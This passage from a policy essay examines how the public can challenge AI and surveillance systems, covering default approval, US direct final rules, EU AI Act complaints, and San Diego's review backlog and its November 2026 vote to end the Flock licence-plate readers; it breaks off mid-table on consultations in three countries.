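Approval by default would let most systems proceed, and reviewers would only have to apply an assembly's rules to contested systems. For instance, a hospital would announce that it planned to use an AI scribe and could go ahead unless a patients' organisation objected and gave reasons. Software that schedules the hospital's cleaners would also go ahead without a meeting unless the cleaners asked for one.

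Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the right to challenge matters in a democracy because people disagree about what the public interest requires, and no single consultation can settle it. The right gives people another chance to raise objections that a deliberating group left out, and companies that expect a challenge have a reason to listen earlier. Cohen and Suzor want this right in addition to participation and deliberation, and they don't propose default approval. Under default approval, the right would matter much more, because a challenge might be the only outside review a system got.

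*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on procedural justice research, which finds that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority gives reasons they can understand. Abiri wants accessible ways to challenge decisions, impartial review, and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule behind it.

### Objections, appeals and collective challenges

People can challenge a system before it starts, after it has made a decision about them, or together as a group.

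People who object before deployment ask the organisation not to start, or to start on different terms. For example, patients might ask a hospital to keep its scribe out of mental health clinics. Objecting at this stage can prevent harm, but people have to predict the harm first.

An appeal concerns one decision. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how Amsterdam enforces parking rules with cars that read number plates and check them against a national register. If a driver has not paid within five minutes of the scan, an employee checks four photographs for exceptions, such as someone unloading, before the city issues a fine. The driver then has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs. A successful appeal cancels that fine, but the cars keep scanning with the same software.

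In a collective challenge, people contest the whole system. The Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their yearly income. An appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the method was unlawful wherever the government relied on it. According to Cohen and Suzor, exposing the scheme's errors and illegality took complaints, social media campaigns, a whistleblower, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission.

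### Direct final rules

American agencies already approve some regulations by default, in a procedure called direct final rulemaking. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, first recommended it for all suitable rules in ACUS's *Procedures for Noncontroversial and Expedited Rulemaking* (1995). Its current advice is in ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024):

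1. The agency decides that the usual round of public comment is unnecessary and that nobody is likely to object seriously.
2. It publishes the final rule with its reasons and gives the public at least 30 days to comment.
3. If it receives no "significant adverse comment", the rule takes effect, normally at least 30 days after the comment period ends.
4. If it receives one, it withdraws the rule and can start the ordinary procedure. It can save time by publishing a matching proposal on the first day.

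A single comment is enough to force a fuller process if it explains why the rule would be inappropriate, or why it would be ineffective or unacceptable without a change. The agency avoids a second internal review of every routine rule, and anyone who disagrees that a rule is routine can challenge it.

A lot depends on how much an objector has to write. ACUS found in 1995 that some agencies would withdraw a rule if someone merely announced an intention to object, while others required an argument. Lubbers (2024) warned ACUS against a draft that seemed to let people stop a rule just by complaining about the choice of procedure, which would have made direct final rules easier to disrupt. The version ACUS adopted invites comments on the rule's substance.

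Sometimes the procedure works as intended. The Department of Labor (2021) published a direct final rule about its administrative law judges on 11 January 2021 and withdrew it on 25 February.

The Department of Energy treated objectors differently. In May 2025 it used direct final rules to remove several civil rights requirements, including accessibility standards for new buildings that it funds, and promised to withdraw the accessibility rule if it received significant adverse comments by 16 June. The American Council of the Blind's *Status on the Department of Energy's Direct Final Rule* (2025) counts more than 20,000 comments against that rule. A letter published by the Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025) argued that the department was using the procedure to evade ordinary public comment. In July the department acknowledged significant adverse comments, but instead of withdrawing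 the rule it delayed it until September (*Rescinding New Construction Requirements Related to Nondiscrimination in Federally Assisted Programs*, 2025). It delayed three other rules at the same time (E&E News, *DOE punts civil rights rules after public outcry*). In September it delayed the accessibility rule for another 90 days, and in December it delayed a companion rule for the third time.

The objections had some value because they kept the rules from taking effect on schedule. But the same department that had judged the changes uncontroversial also decided what to do when thousands of people disagreed. A hospital or an AI supplier would have the same conflict of interest if it made both decisions about a system it wanted. An outside body should therefore decide which AI systems qualify for default approval, and a valid objection should suspend approval without needing the agreement of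 the organisation that wants the system.

### Complaints and explanations under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies more on complaints about systems already on the market. Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets any person or organisation complain to the national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. They need not show that the system harmed them. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, which is a weaker duty than reviewing the system after every complaint. Complaints about the listed high-risk uses will have little legal basis until the postponed duties apply in December 2027.

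The Act's right to an explanation covers fewer people but entitles them to specific information. According to *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the right applies when an organisation has based a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

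Someone who loses a benefit could learn in this way that a fraud score had counted against her. To get the benefit back, she would still have to use the ordinary appeal. The European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms that the Act leaves that appeal in place. The explanation helps her argue that the score was wrong, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider her case or the software.

Article 89 of the *EU AI Act* gives companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model their own right to complain. They must give reasons, describe the facts and name the provisions they think the model's developer has broken. The maker of an AI scribe, for example, could report a fault in the underlying language model, and would probably understand the fault better than any patient. But the scribe's maker depends on the model's developer. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation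 on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) warns that the developer could retaliate by raising prices or by degrading or terminating access, and recommends keeping complainants' names confidential by default. The draft regulation would let these companies comment before the European Commission closes a case, and Uuk wants civil society organisations and independent researchers to have a formal way to submit evidence too.

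### Choices in designing a challenge procedure

A government that wanted to approve AI systems by default would have to make at least seven choices. In most of them, the option that keeps reviews few and quick also makes it harder to bring a challenge.

| Choice | Fewer or faster reviews | Easier access |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | An entry in an online register | Plain-language notice to the people affected |
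| Standing | Only people who can show personal harm | Any resident or organisation |
| Evidence | Proof of a fault | A reason to suspect one, which the provider must answer |
| Deadline | 30 days after the announcement | Any time, including after updates |
| Use during the review | The system keeps running | The system stops |
| Reviewer | The organisation that uses the system | An independent body |
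| Remedy | Correct one decision | Correct or withdraw the system |

People cannot contest a system they have never heard of, so the first requirement is notice. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey et al., 2024), a report on a workshop about government AI, recommends two kinds. An agency should tell the public before it adopts a system, so that people can challenge the system before it treats large numbers of them unfairly. After using automation in someone's case, the agency should also tell that person, in enough detail for them to know what they would need to show to contest the decision.

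Rules on standing determine whether a patients' organisation can act for patients who are too ill or too busy. *Conceptualising Contestability* examines what companies, universities and members of the public told the Australian government about its draft AI principles. Several respondents wanted class actions, because AI tends to affect people as members of a group. One information commissioner wanted people to be able to object if an algorithm might affect them in future. If standing is open, a rival supplier could object simply to delay a competitor. Cohen and Suzor would deal with bad faith by setting objective criteria for standing rather than letting officials invite the groups they prefer.

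Challengers can rarely prove a fault, because the provider holds the data and the software. Several submissions in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) point out how hard it is for individuals to contest a system's design or training data. Under a fairer rule, the challenger would give a plausible reason and the provider would then have to answer it. The provider must also keep the evidence. Landau and colleagues want agencies to record each version of a system so that they can reproduce a disputed decision. Otherwise, an agency that updates its fraud software in May might be unable to show why the software flagged someone in March.

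A 30-day deadline suits a regulation because people can read all of it in advance. The faults of an AI system often appear only in use, so people must also be able to challenge it later. Deadlines can also bind the reviewer. De Mooy proposes letting developers release a frontier model once the time limit for review has passed.

Whether a system should keep running during a review depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A city can refund a parking fine, but a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. American agencies face a similar choice with "interim final" rules, which can take effect before the agency considers any comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States noted in 1995 that people expect agencies to be less willing to change a rule once it is final, and are less likely to comment. A hospital that has trained its staff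 on an AI scribe may be just as reluctant to change it. Stopping every contested system would avoid this problem, but it would let one weak objection hold up a useful tool. A reviewer could instead be allowed to suspend a system when the risk is serious, much as the draft EU procedure would let the Commission order interim measures against a general-purpose model.

The organisation that uses a system can reverse a bad decision fastest, but it is judging itself. Courts are independent but slow and expensive. Amsterdam combines the two. Civil servants handle complaints, an internal committee hears objections, and an ombudsperson and a judge come after that. Most cases can end early, as long as people who lose at the first stage have the money and patience to continue.

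Remedies can be both accessible and scalable. Correcting a whole system takes longer than correcting one decision, but it can prevent thousands of later appeals. The organisation needs the contractual power to make such corrections. Civil servants told Alfrink and colleagues that the city's supplier contracts typically last three years, and that it cannot add requirements until the next tender. Landau and colleagues recommend planning an "off-ramp", a way to stop using automation if people prove unable to contest it properly.

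### An invented example with 10,000 systems

Some invented figures illustrate how much work default approval could save and how much harm it could miss. Suppose a country has N = 10,000 AI systems, of which H = 200 are harmful. People challenge each harmful system with probability q = 0.4 and each harmless one with probability f = 0.03. Each challenge leads to one review, and reviewers always reach the right answer.

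Reviews = Hq + (N − H)f = 200 × 0.4 + 9,800 × 0.03 = 80 + 294 = 374

Harmful systems missed = H(1 − q) = 200 × 0.6 = 120

Reviewers look at 374 systems, fewer than 4% of the total, and find 80 of the 200 harmful ones. If they picked the same number at random, they would find only seven or eight. Challenges therefore direct scarce attention well, but more than half of the harmful systems stay in use.

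Now suppose the people harmed rarely know about the system or rarely have the means to complain, so q falls to 0.1. Advocates might raise q back to 0.4, but they might also object to twice as many harmless systems.

| | q | f | Reviews | Harmful systems found | Harmful systems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.4 | 0.03 | 374 | 80 | 120 |
| Few people know or can complain | 0.1 | 0.03 | 314 | 20 | 180 |
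| Advocates help people complain | 0.4 | 0.06 | 668 | 80 | 120 |

When fewer people can complain, the number of reviews falls from 374 to 314, and 60 more harmful systems escape review. An official who tracked only the workload would mistake this for an improvement, so a low number of challenges is poor evidence that systems are safe. Advocates add 354 reviews and find 60 more harmful systems, which is about six extra reviews for each one found. That would be worthwhile for software that stops people's benefits, but not for software that recommends library books.

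### Organisation, separate powers and independent information

Cohen and Suzor name three conditions that public contestation needs, and each would help to raise q.

People must be able to organise because a group can pool money, time and technical knowledge, but most existing procedures accept only individual complaints about individual outcomes. Class actions are also difficult because claimants need a recognised legal claim, proof of what caused the harm and, in some countries, a concrete injury. Courts may insist on assessing each person's damages separately, and lawyers have little reason to take a case when the likely damages are low. Wider standing helps only if the law sets limits on AI that a court can enforce. Cohen and Suzor therefore want groups to be able to contest the rules as well as their application.

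Power must also be divided among several bodies that can check one another. Cohen and Suzor give the example of drug companies, where a production manager who wants to overrule an adverse finding by quality control may need the chief executive's signature. An AI company's auditors, safety staff and ethics board could act as similar checks if the company could not easily dismiss or ignore them. Members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company failed to consult them about Taser-equipped drones for schools. Government buyers can also check companies by writing public values into contracts. Cohen and Suzor suggest letting public interest groups enforce these contracts. A patients' organisation could then sue a supplier that broke its promise to delete recordings.

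Finally, challengers need information from sources besides the company. Cohen and Suzor propose publishing audits and conformity assessments, with limited redactions, and giving the public a right to request information from technology companies. They also want public databases of incidents, which can bring people together as well as inform them. On Turkopticon, for example, people who do small online tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk warn one another about bad jobs, and its organisers campaign for better conditions.

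### Five loops and unequal reporting

Organisations also have to learn from the challenges they receive. Alfrink and colleagues made a short video about an imaginary contestable camera car that looks for rubbish in the street, and discussed it with 17 civil servants who work with AI in Amsterdam. In the model they drew from these interviews, voters elect politicians, whose policies developers turn into software, which then helps to make decisions. Five loops run back from the decisions and the people they affect:

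1. A resident contests a decision, such as a fine.
2. Residents contest how developers build the system.
3. Residents contest the policy behind it.
4. The city studies all the appeals together and corrects the software.
5. The city studies all the appeals together and changes the policy.

Amsterdam concentrated on the first two. The fourth and fifth matter most for scale, because the city can fix a fault for everyone once a few people report it. One civil servant thought that ten similar complaints should prompt the city to look for a common cause. Landau and colleagues also advise agencies to monitor challenges, because a high rate may mean that a system needs to be redesigned or shut down.

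But some people complain much more than others, which the civil servants called "reporting inequality". Affluent neighbourhoods in Amsterdam report more stray rubbish than disadvantaged ones and get better service as a result. Partly to correct this, the city was testing cameras that detect rubbish, but some of the civil servants feared that a right to contest the cameras would bring the inequality back.

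Suppose software makes 100 wrongful decisions in each of two districts. If 30% of the people affected complain in the first district and 5% in the second, the city receives 30 complaints from the first and five from the second. A rule that ten complaints trigger a review would protect only the first district. The city could lower the threshold where people rarely complain, or check a random sample of decisions in both districts. Many of the civil servants wanted officials to weigh the complaints, which could correct for inequality but would also give officials more room to ignore complaints they disliked.

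### Rights in force in North Carolina

Default approval is hard to justify where people have no right to bring a challenge. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) looked for such rights in 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states. They found that, as of 8 September 2026, no instrument in force gave people an AI-specific right to challenge or correct a decision that North Carolina had made with AI. The finding covers only that state's own systems. North Carolina accounted for 31 of the documents, and the other 18 states for one report each, too little to establish what rights their residents have.

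Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty on an agency from a right that a person can use. Under North Carolina's rules, agencies must notify people whom an AI system may affect, but the rules expressly create no enforceable right. If an agency forgets to notify a benefit claimant, she cannot use those rules to make it do so. She can still appeal the loss of her benefit through a county hearing, a state hearing and the courts. But if she doesn't know the agency used AI, she has little reason to question the software.

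The state did require agencies to list their AI systems. The governor could order that alone, but an enforceable right needs the legislature, and a complaints office needs staff. A roadmap published in July 2026 recommends a public feedback mechanism by December 2026 and disclosure of AI in benefit decisions by March 2027, but it is only advisory. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that people may come to trust a government because it publishes such lists and plans, before anyone can challenge its systems. They present this as a risk to test and have not shown that it happens.

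Colorado went further in May 2026, when it replaced its AI Act with a law that gives consumers notice, correction and human review from January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so if a company ignores a consumer, the consumer must rely on the state to act.

### The burden on people who are harmed

Under default approval, people harmed by a system must do work that regulators or developers would otherwise do. They have to notice the harm, connect it to the software, find the right office and argue their case, often while ill or short of money. The consultancy KPMG told the Australian government that the "onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims". Landau and colleagues add that low-income people often cannot pay a lawyer, that free legal services have very little capacity, and that appealing can take time away from work or caring for relatives. Civil servants in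 Amsterdam said that existing procedures could make people feel like offenders.

Public funding for advocates would help with some of this. An advocate who handles a hundred benefit cases may recognise a fault that looks like bad luck to each claimant. Drivers in Amsterdam can already use a free service that contests parking fines for them, but parking fines are simple and alike, and an advocate needs far more time to contest a fraud score.

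Collective standing further reduces the burden on individuals. If one organisation can challenge a fraud detection system for everyone it affects, most claimants do not have to do anything. This works well for groups that already have an organisation, such as blind Americans, but badly for people who don't know they have anything in common, such as job applicants rejected by the same software.

Automatic triggers protect people who never complain. A regulator could review a system after a serious incident, after an update that adds a new function, or whenever an organisation wants to use it for a sensitive purpose. Suppose, in the invented example, that 1,000 of the 10,000 systems serve sensitive purposes such as policing and welfare, and that these include 100 of the 200 harmful ones. The regulator reviews all 1,000. With q at 0.1 and f at 0.03, challenges to the other 9,000 lead to another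 277 reviews, which find ten more harmful systems. Compared with relying on challenges alone, the number of reviews rises from 314 to 1,277, and the number of harmful systems missed falls from 180 to 90.

Those 1,000 systems now go through expert review, with its costs and delays, instead of default approval. The other 9,000 can still proceed unless someone objects. Someone also has to decide which purposes are sensitive, and suppliers should not be able to escape review by describing a product differently, as makers of AI scribes can by not mentioning diagnosis.

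## Can public review keep up with the number of systems?

San Diego, California, has tried since 2022 to put every surveillance tool it uses through public review. The Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance, which the city council passed that August, covers software and devices that collect or analyse information about people. These include tools that use AI, such as licence-plate readers and facial recognition, and tools that may not, such as simple trail cameras. The ordinance does not cover AI systems used for other purposes, such as a chatbot that drafts letters. San Diego is therefore a better test of how a city copes with a long list of reviews than of how hard AI is to review.

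The ordinance followed a dispute over streetlights. According to a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA as *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), the city agreed about ten years ago to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors to collect data on traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realise that about 3,000 of the streetlights had cameras, and began using the footage in 2018. Privacy and civil rights groups formed the TRUST SD Coalition, which includes PANA, an organisation that works with immigrants and refugees. The city switched the cameras off in 2020, and the coalition wrote the first draft of the ordinance.

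### From use policy to yearly review

The current rules are in San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), and Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* describes how the police follow them:

1. A department writes a use policy, which sets out who may use the tool, for what purposes, and how long the city keeps the data.
2. It holds at least one community meeting in every council district where it will use the tool. The city has nine districts.
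3. It writes an impact report on how the tool works, what it costs, whom it may harm and what alternatives exist. The report includes residents' comments.
4. The Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, reviews both documents and advises the council. If it takes no action within 90 days, the department can go to the council without its advice.
5. The council votes. It can approve a tool only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the policy safeguards civil rights, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.
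6. Every year the department reports on each approved tool, the board advises whether to continue, change or stop its use, and the council decides.

A department has to cover 23 subjects in the first two documents and 13 more in each yearly report. Residents and the board can influence the decision, but only the council can refuse a tool.

### A backlog of 300 tools

The council originally gave departments one year to take all their existing tools through these steps. Shortly before the council passed the ordinance, *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst, 2022) reported that departments had listed about 400 tools, more than half of them in the police department. Nobody had yet checked the list, which included duplicates, video-meeting software such as Zoom, and search engines. Three months before the deadline, no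 tool had completed the process, according to Governing, a magazine on state and local government.

By July 2023, San Diego's count of surveillance tools stood at about 300. At a council meeting that month, a city official calculated that holding a community meeting on each tool in each of nine districts would take 2,700 meetings, the news site StateScoop reported. The council voted unanimously to extend the approval deadline to September 2026 (KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology* (2023)). Ike Anyanetu, who chaired the board, said the city could meet the new deadline by reviewing seven or eight tools a month.

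The board usually meets one evening a month. If it spent two hours on eight tools, each would get 15 minutes, including public comments. Every approved tool also needs a yearly review. With 300 approved tools, the board would have to do 25 of these reviews a month, in addition to reviewing new tools.

The original ordinance required departments to submit at least one tool a month. At that rate, 300 tools would take 25 years, so departments working at the minimum pace could not have met the one-year deadline.

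### The exemptions of 2024

In 2023, officials considered listing especially intrusive tools, such as drones and DNA databases, and setting a deadline only for those. Anyanetu told KPBS (2023) that the board understood the position of the mayor's office and that these were the tools the board really needed to examine. The council instead kept a broad definition and, in early 2024, added exemptions at the mayor's request.

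Many of the exemptions cover things few residents would call surveillance, such as office printers, credit card machines and search engines. But the council also exempted sensitive systems, including criminal history databases, security cameras on city buildings, emergency dispatch systems, and any software the police use to analyse data from approved or exempt tools.

The city soon applied that last exemption to Flock Nova, software that combines data from sources such as licence-plate readers and emergency calls, which the police acquired in December 2025. Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reports that the city therefore did not tell the board, the council or the public. The police said that they were not using the software and had no plans to add plate-reader data. Tim Blood, the board's current chair, did not dispute the city's interpretation, but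 he wanted the board to be involved in borderline cases before the city signs a contract. As volunteers, the board's members do not know what the city is buying.

Combining data can reveal more about a person than any single source, so an exemption for analysis software is risky even if each source has passed a review. Such an exemption would also let a department add new AI analysis to old cameras without returning to the board.

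The list shrank from more than 300 tools in 2023 to about 80 in 2026. The 2026 total combines 54 police tools whose yearly reports the board considered in April, 24 tools in other departments that it still had to review in July, and a few fire department tools. Exemptions probably account for much of the difference, but the city also had duplicates to merge.

### The tools left over in September 2026

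In April, staff expected San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board to finish reviewing the remaining tools by September. By July, they expected it only to start by then, because departments were still writing the documents (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *Minutes of Meeting*, 2026). The 24 tools belonged to about 11 departments, including the library, parks and the city attorney's office. The chair then cancelled the August meeting, and the notice (Blood, *Privacy Advisory Board*, 2026) set the next one for 10 September, a day after the deadline.

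No public record known as of December 2026 shows that the board has reviewed any of the 24. The city probably did not have to stop using them. Under the 2024 amendments, the deadline starts a process in which the board ranks the tools and departments begin, within 60 days, to submit at least one a month. At that minimum pace, the last of the 24 would reach the board in late 2028. The ordinance explicitly orders the city to stop using an existing tool only if the council has considered it and then failed to approve it within four meetings, so the rule does not apply to a tool that never reaches the council.

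A court might take a stricter view, because another clause requires the city to get the council's approval before using a tool in any way that an approved policy does not describe. Someone the city had watched with an unapproved tool could try to sue. But the city would first have 30 days to correct the violation, and a successful claimant could recover at most $15,000 in legal fees, so few lawyers would take such a case over a library's software.

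### Two explanations for the backlog

One explanation is that public review cannot scale if people examine tools one at a time. San Diego's experience after 2023 partly supports this. None of the police department's tools had finished the process by July 2023, but all 54 presumably had by April 2026, since only approved tools need yearly reports. That is fewer than two a month, and at that pace the original 300 would have taken about 15 years. The board eventually stopped doing separate yearly reviews and accepted 53 of the police tools in a single vote.

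The other explanation is that the city put too much on the list and gave the reviewers too little help. In October 2020, in a report attached to the budget analysis, the city's own lawyers had warned that the definition of "surveillance" appeared broader than in Oakland's ordinance, on which San Diego's was largely based. They had found no other city that counted the product of a tool, such as a recording or a report, as surveillance technology. Seattle, by contrast, excluded information that people had knowingly agreed to provide. Government Technology reports that San Diego's ordinance initially covered even the GPS devices of rubbish collectors.

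The paperwork could also be excessively detailed. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Meetings* page lists separate use policies for at least fifteen drone models, including two versions of the same DJI Phantom. A single policy for small drones with cameras could have replaced many of them.

The board had little support. In 2022 the city budgeted $162,000 for one full-time post to implement the ordinance. In July 2024, KPBS (2024) reported that the board had vacancies and that departments had sent it few of their hundreds of tools. Another member resigned in March 2026. That month, more than three years after the ordinance took effect, the board published its first guide to the process, with templates for the documents.

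Public participation does not appear to have been the bottleneck. The best evidence is that finished documents did not pile up in front of the board, which was often waiting for departments. It postponed a fire department system in March 2026 because the item was not ready, and it canceled a meeting in August while 24 tools were outstanding. The 90-day limit would have stopped the board from holding up finished documents anyway.

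Writing documents is part of reviewing each tool, so supporters of the first explanation can fairly call slow departments a drawback of the method. But the public part of the review did not cause the delays, because a department would have been just as late if it had to write the same documents for an expert regulator.

The early failure therefore had more to do with scope and support than with participation. But the first explanation is stronger for the long run, because even with a sensible list, each tool needs a review every year for as long as the city keeps it. A volunteer board with about 80 tools would have to review six or seven a month.

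### Flock and the vote of November 2026

The licence-plate readers show how the process worked for a tool that many residents cared about. In 2023 the board advised the council to reject both Flock Safety's software and Ubicquia's streetlight cameras because the police had not provided required information, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023). The council approved the readers 6–3 anyway. Their first yearly review did not reach the council until December 2025 (OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?*, 2025). The board had advised the city to stop using the readers unless it made changes, but the city kept using them.

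The board tried again at a special meeting on 30 April 2026. It separated the plate readers from the other 53 police tools and unanimously advised against continued use of the readers until the police met its recommendations (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *Minutes of Special Meeting*, 2026).

In October, council member Stephen Whitburn gave opponents of the contract a majority (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). Eight days later, a council committee voted unanimously to advance the cancellation (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*). On 16 November, the full council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw authorisation for the plate readers, and 5–2 to withdraw it for the streetlight cameras.

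The council held the second vote because the city could not separate the two systems in its nearly $12 million contract (Balc, 2026, *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*). Two council members who opposed the plate readers would have kept the cameras. Separate contracts would have let the council judge each system on its merits. Almost all police officers lost access to the systems by noon the next day, and Flock confirmed later that week that it had disconnected its services.

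### What yearly review and the coalition contributed

Yearly review gave the council a regular chance to reconsider. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) notes that the council can use the review to renegotiate, change or cancel an authorisation. Opponents did not have to prove in court that the licence plate readers had harmed anyone, or wait for the contract to expire. The police also had to publish information every year that opponents could check.

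The coalition did much of the checking. San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026) describes a presentation on the police reports that the coalition gave the board in April 2026. The coalition pointed to violations that the police's own audits had found, and to tools that had changed but that the police had reported as unchanged. An unpaid board would have struggled to find such problems in 54 reports by itself.

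Organised groups can also bring many people to a meeting. The minutes of the special meeting in April list 38 public comments, mostly against Flock or surveillance in general. Two people commented at the March meeting (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026)), and the July minutes name one speaker and summarise one online comment. Residents gave most of their attention to a single system, which makes review manageable, but they scrutinised the others far less.

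Neither yearly review nor the coalition was enough alone. Campaigners got the first streetlight cameras switched off in 2020, before the ordinance existed. In December 2025 the city kept its plate readers despite a yearly review and an organised opposition, including several dozen people who rallied at City Hall. Council members later changed their positions, around the time the city learned that an officer may have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The Union-Tribune also mentions a national campaign against Flock and fear of the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. Yearly review made it easier to act on these concerns, but San Diego had used the readers for well over two years by then.

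### San Francisco and Austin

San Francisco's older ordinance, from 2019, requires the police to report publicly on surveillance technology and bans facial recognition. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* calls the ordinance a success because the city's supervisors get a report on new tools every year. The October 2025 article criticises Supervisor Matt Dorsey's attempt to change the law.

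San Francisco voters had already loosened the rules in March 2024 with Proposition E, which lets police start using a new tool and submit its policy within a year. This is close to approval by default. Police don't have to wait to use a tool, but the supervisors then have to judge one that officers already rely on, much as San Diego's council did with Flock.

Austin, Texas, has tried to anticipate the workload. Council members discussed a draft on the Austin Council Forum, their online message board. They proposed an exemption process for tools with little or no risk and raised the time for writing policies on existing tools from 180 to 270 days. San Diego allowed a year and finished nothing, so Austin's deadline is realistic only if the exemptions cover most existing tools or departments get much more help.

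### What sorting, grouping and paid staff could save

Sorting by risk saves the most work, because a tool taken off the review list no longer needs meetings, documents or yearly reports. San Diego's list shrank by roughly three quarters after 2023. But the Flock Nova contract shows what can go wrong when the city sorts tools without telling the reviewers. Departments could send the board a monthly list of the tools they consider exempt, with a sentence on what each does, and let the board choose any of them for review. This would take much less work than a full review and would make wrong exemptions easier to catch.

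The ordinance requires the board to rank existing tools by their possible effect on civil rights, taking into account how much departments depend on them. For the last 24 tools, however, the board chose to go department by department because it thought this would be most efficient. A library tool would therefore come before a parks tool, even if the parks tool collected more sensitive data. The board could have reviewed the riskiest few first and grouped the rest.

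Grouping means fewer community meetings as well as fewer votes. The table shows how many meetings the 54 police tools need, assuming the police use each tool in all nine districts.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool separately in each district | 54 × 9 | 486 |
| One meeting per tool, broadcast to every district | 54 × 1 | 54 |
| One broadcast meeting for every nine similar tools | 54 ÷ 9 | 6 |

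The police already tend to hold one central meeting and broadcast it to other sites, where an officer answers questions. The official's figure of 2,700 therefore reflects the way of following the ordinance that requires the most meetings. Broadcasting would have cut the number to 300, and combining those meetings in groups of nine would have cut it to about 34. The budget analyst had suggested combined meetings and combined yearly reports in 2022, before the council passed the ordinance.

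Reviewing tools in groups works best when the tools raise the same questions. Residents can sensibly discuss fifteen small drones together, or the call-recording software of several departments, which the board planned to review as one item. The 53 police tools had less in common, since they included drones, tracking devices and services that search personal records. The coalition had raised specific concerns about several of them, and one resident objected in April that the board was meant to examine every tool "one by one". The board accepted all 53 with the expectation that the police would "immediately and fully" carry out its recommendations, although it is only advisory and cannot compel them to.

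A group review is safer if anyone who gives a reason can have a tool removed from the group and reviewed separately. The board removed the plate readers on its own initiative. A public right to have tools removed would resemble the right of challenge under default approval, except that tools nobody singled out would still get a brief review. Sharing the work on common risks, as in the three-layer design for foundation models, would also shorten the separate reviews.

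Paid staff could remove the delay that held up most of San Diego's reviews, though they would not reduce the number of reviews. The budget analyst thought the police and the city attorney's office might each ask for one or two more people, at $100,000 to $150,000 a position, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year in total. Because these employees would work for the departments under review, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board would also need its own person to check their claims. The board's manual, *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026), calls for auditors who are independent of the staff they inspect.

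Grouping and staffing together could clear the remaining queue fairly quickly. If the board reviewed one department's tools each month, it would finish all 24 tools in 11 months instead of 24 months, as long as the documents arrived on time.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The 24 remaining tools could serve as a small trial of public review. They come from a narrower list than the one that overwhelmed the city in 2023, and most probably carry less risk than police tools. The city would have to fill the board's seats and give departments enough staff to finish their documents. If the queue still grew, the likely cause would be reviewing tools one at a time. If it cleared, the earlier backlog would seem to have come more from an overly broad list and too little support.

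The city could learn more by recording how long each tool spends at each step and how many staff hours its review takes. Long waits for a department's documents would call for different reforms than long waits for a community meeting or a council vote. The city should record staff hours for both grouped and separate reviews, since reviewing nine tools together may take far more hours than reviewing one if residents ask about each tool.

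Comparing cities would help to separate the effects of scope and support, because San Diego started with neither a narrow scope nor enough support. If a city with a narrow list and a volunteer board keeps up, but a city with a broad list and paid analysts does not, scope matters more. The cities would have to count tools in the same way, since one could list its drones as a single entry and another as fifteen.

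A board can clear any queue by approving everything in it, so speed alone could be misleading. San Diego could pay an independent auditor to examine five of the 53 tools in depth, chosen at random, much as random checks under default approval catch harm that nobody reports. If the auditor found serious problems that the group review had missed, the board would have kept up only by reviewing less carefully.

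## Does public input change what is built and deployed?

Public input has influence when it leads an organisation to change, delay or refuse a rule or a system. A record should link the decision to the input, because the organisation may have planned the change anyway. Suppose patients ask a hospital to delete an AI scribe's recordings after a week instead of a month. The patients had influence if the hospital's board shortens the period and gives their request as the reason in its minutes, but probably not if the supplier had already announced the shorter period.

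San Diego's withdrawal of its licence-plate readers counts as a refusal with public objections on record. The Snohomish assembly also recorded what it wanted, but as of December 2026 it was not known to have changed any county rule. Such records can mislead, because officials may credit the public for something they already wanted, and a company that expects objections may drop a plan before anyone writes to it.

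### Comments on AI policy in three countries

Many governments invite the public to submit written comments on AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three such consultations. It grouped the respondents and examined how each government publicised its consultation, what background material it offered, and whether it showed how it had used the comments.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
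|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | A national roadmap for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
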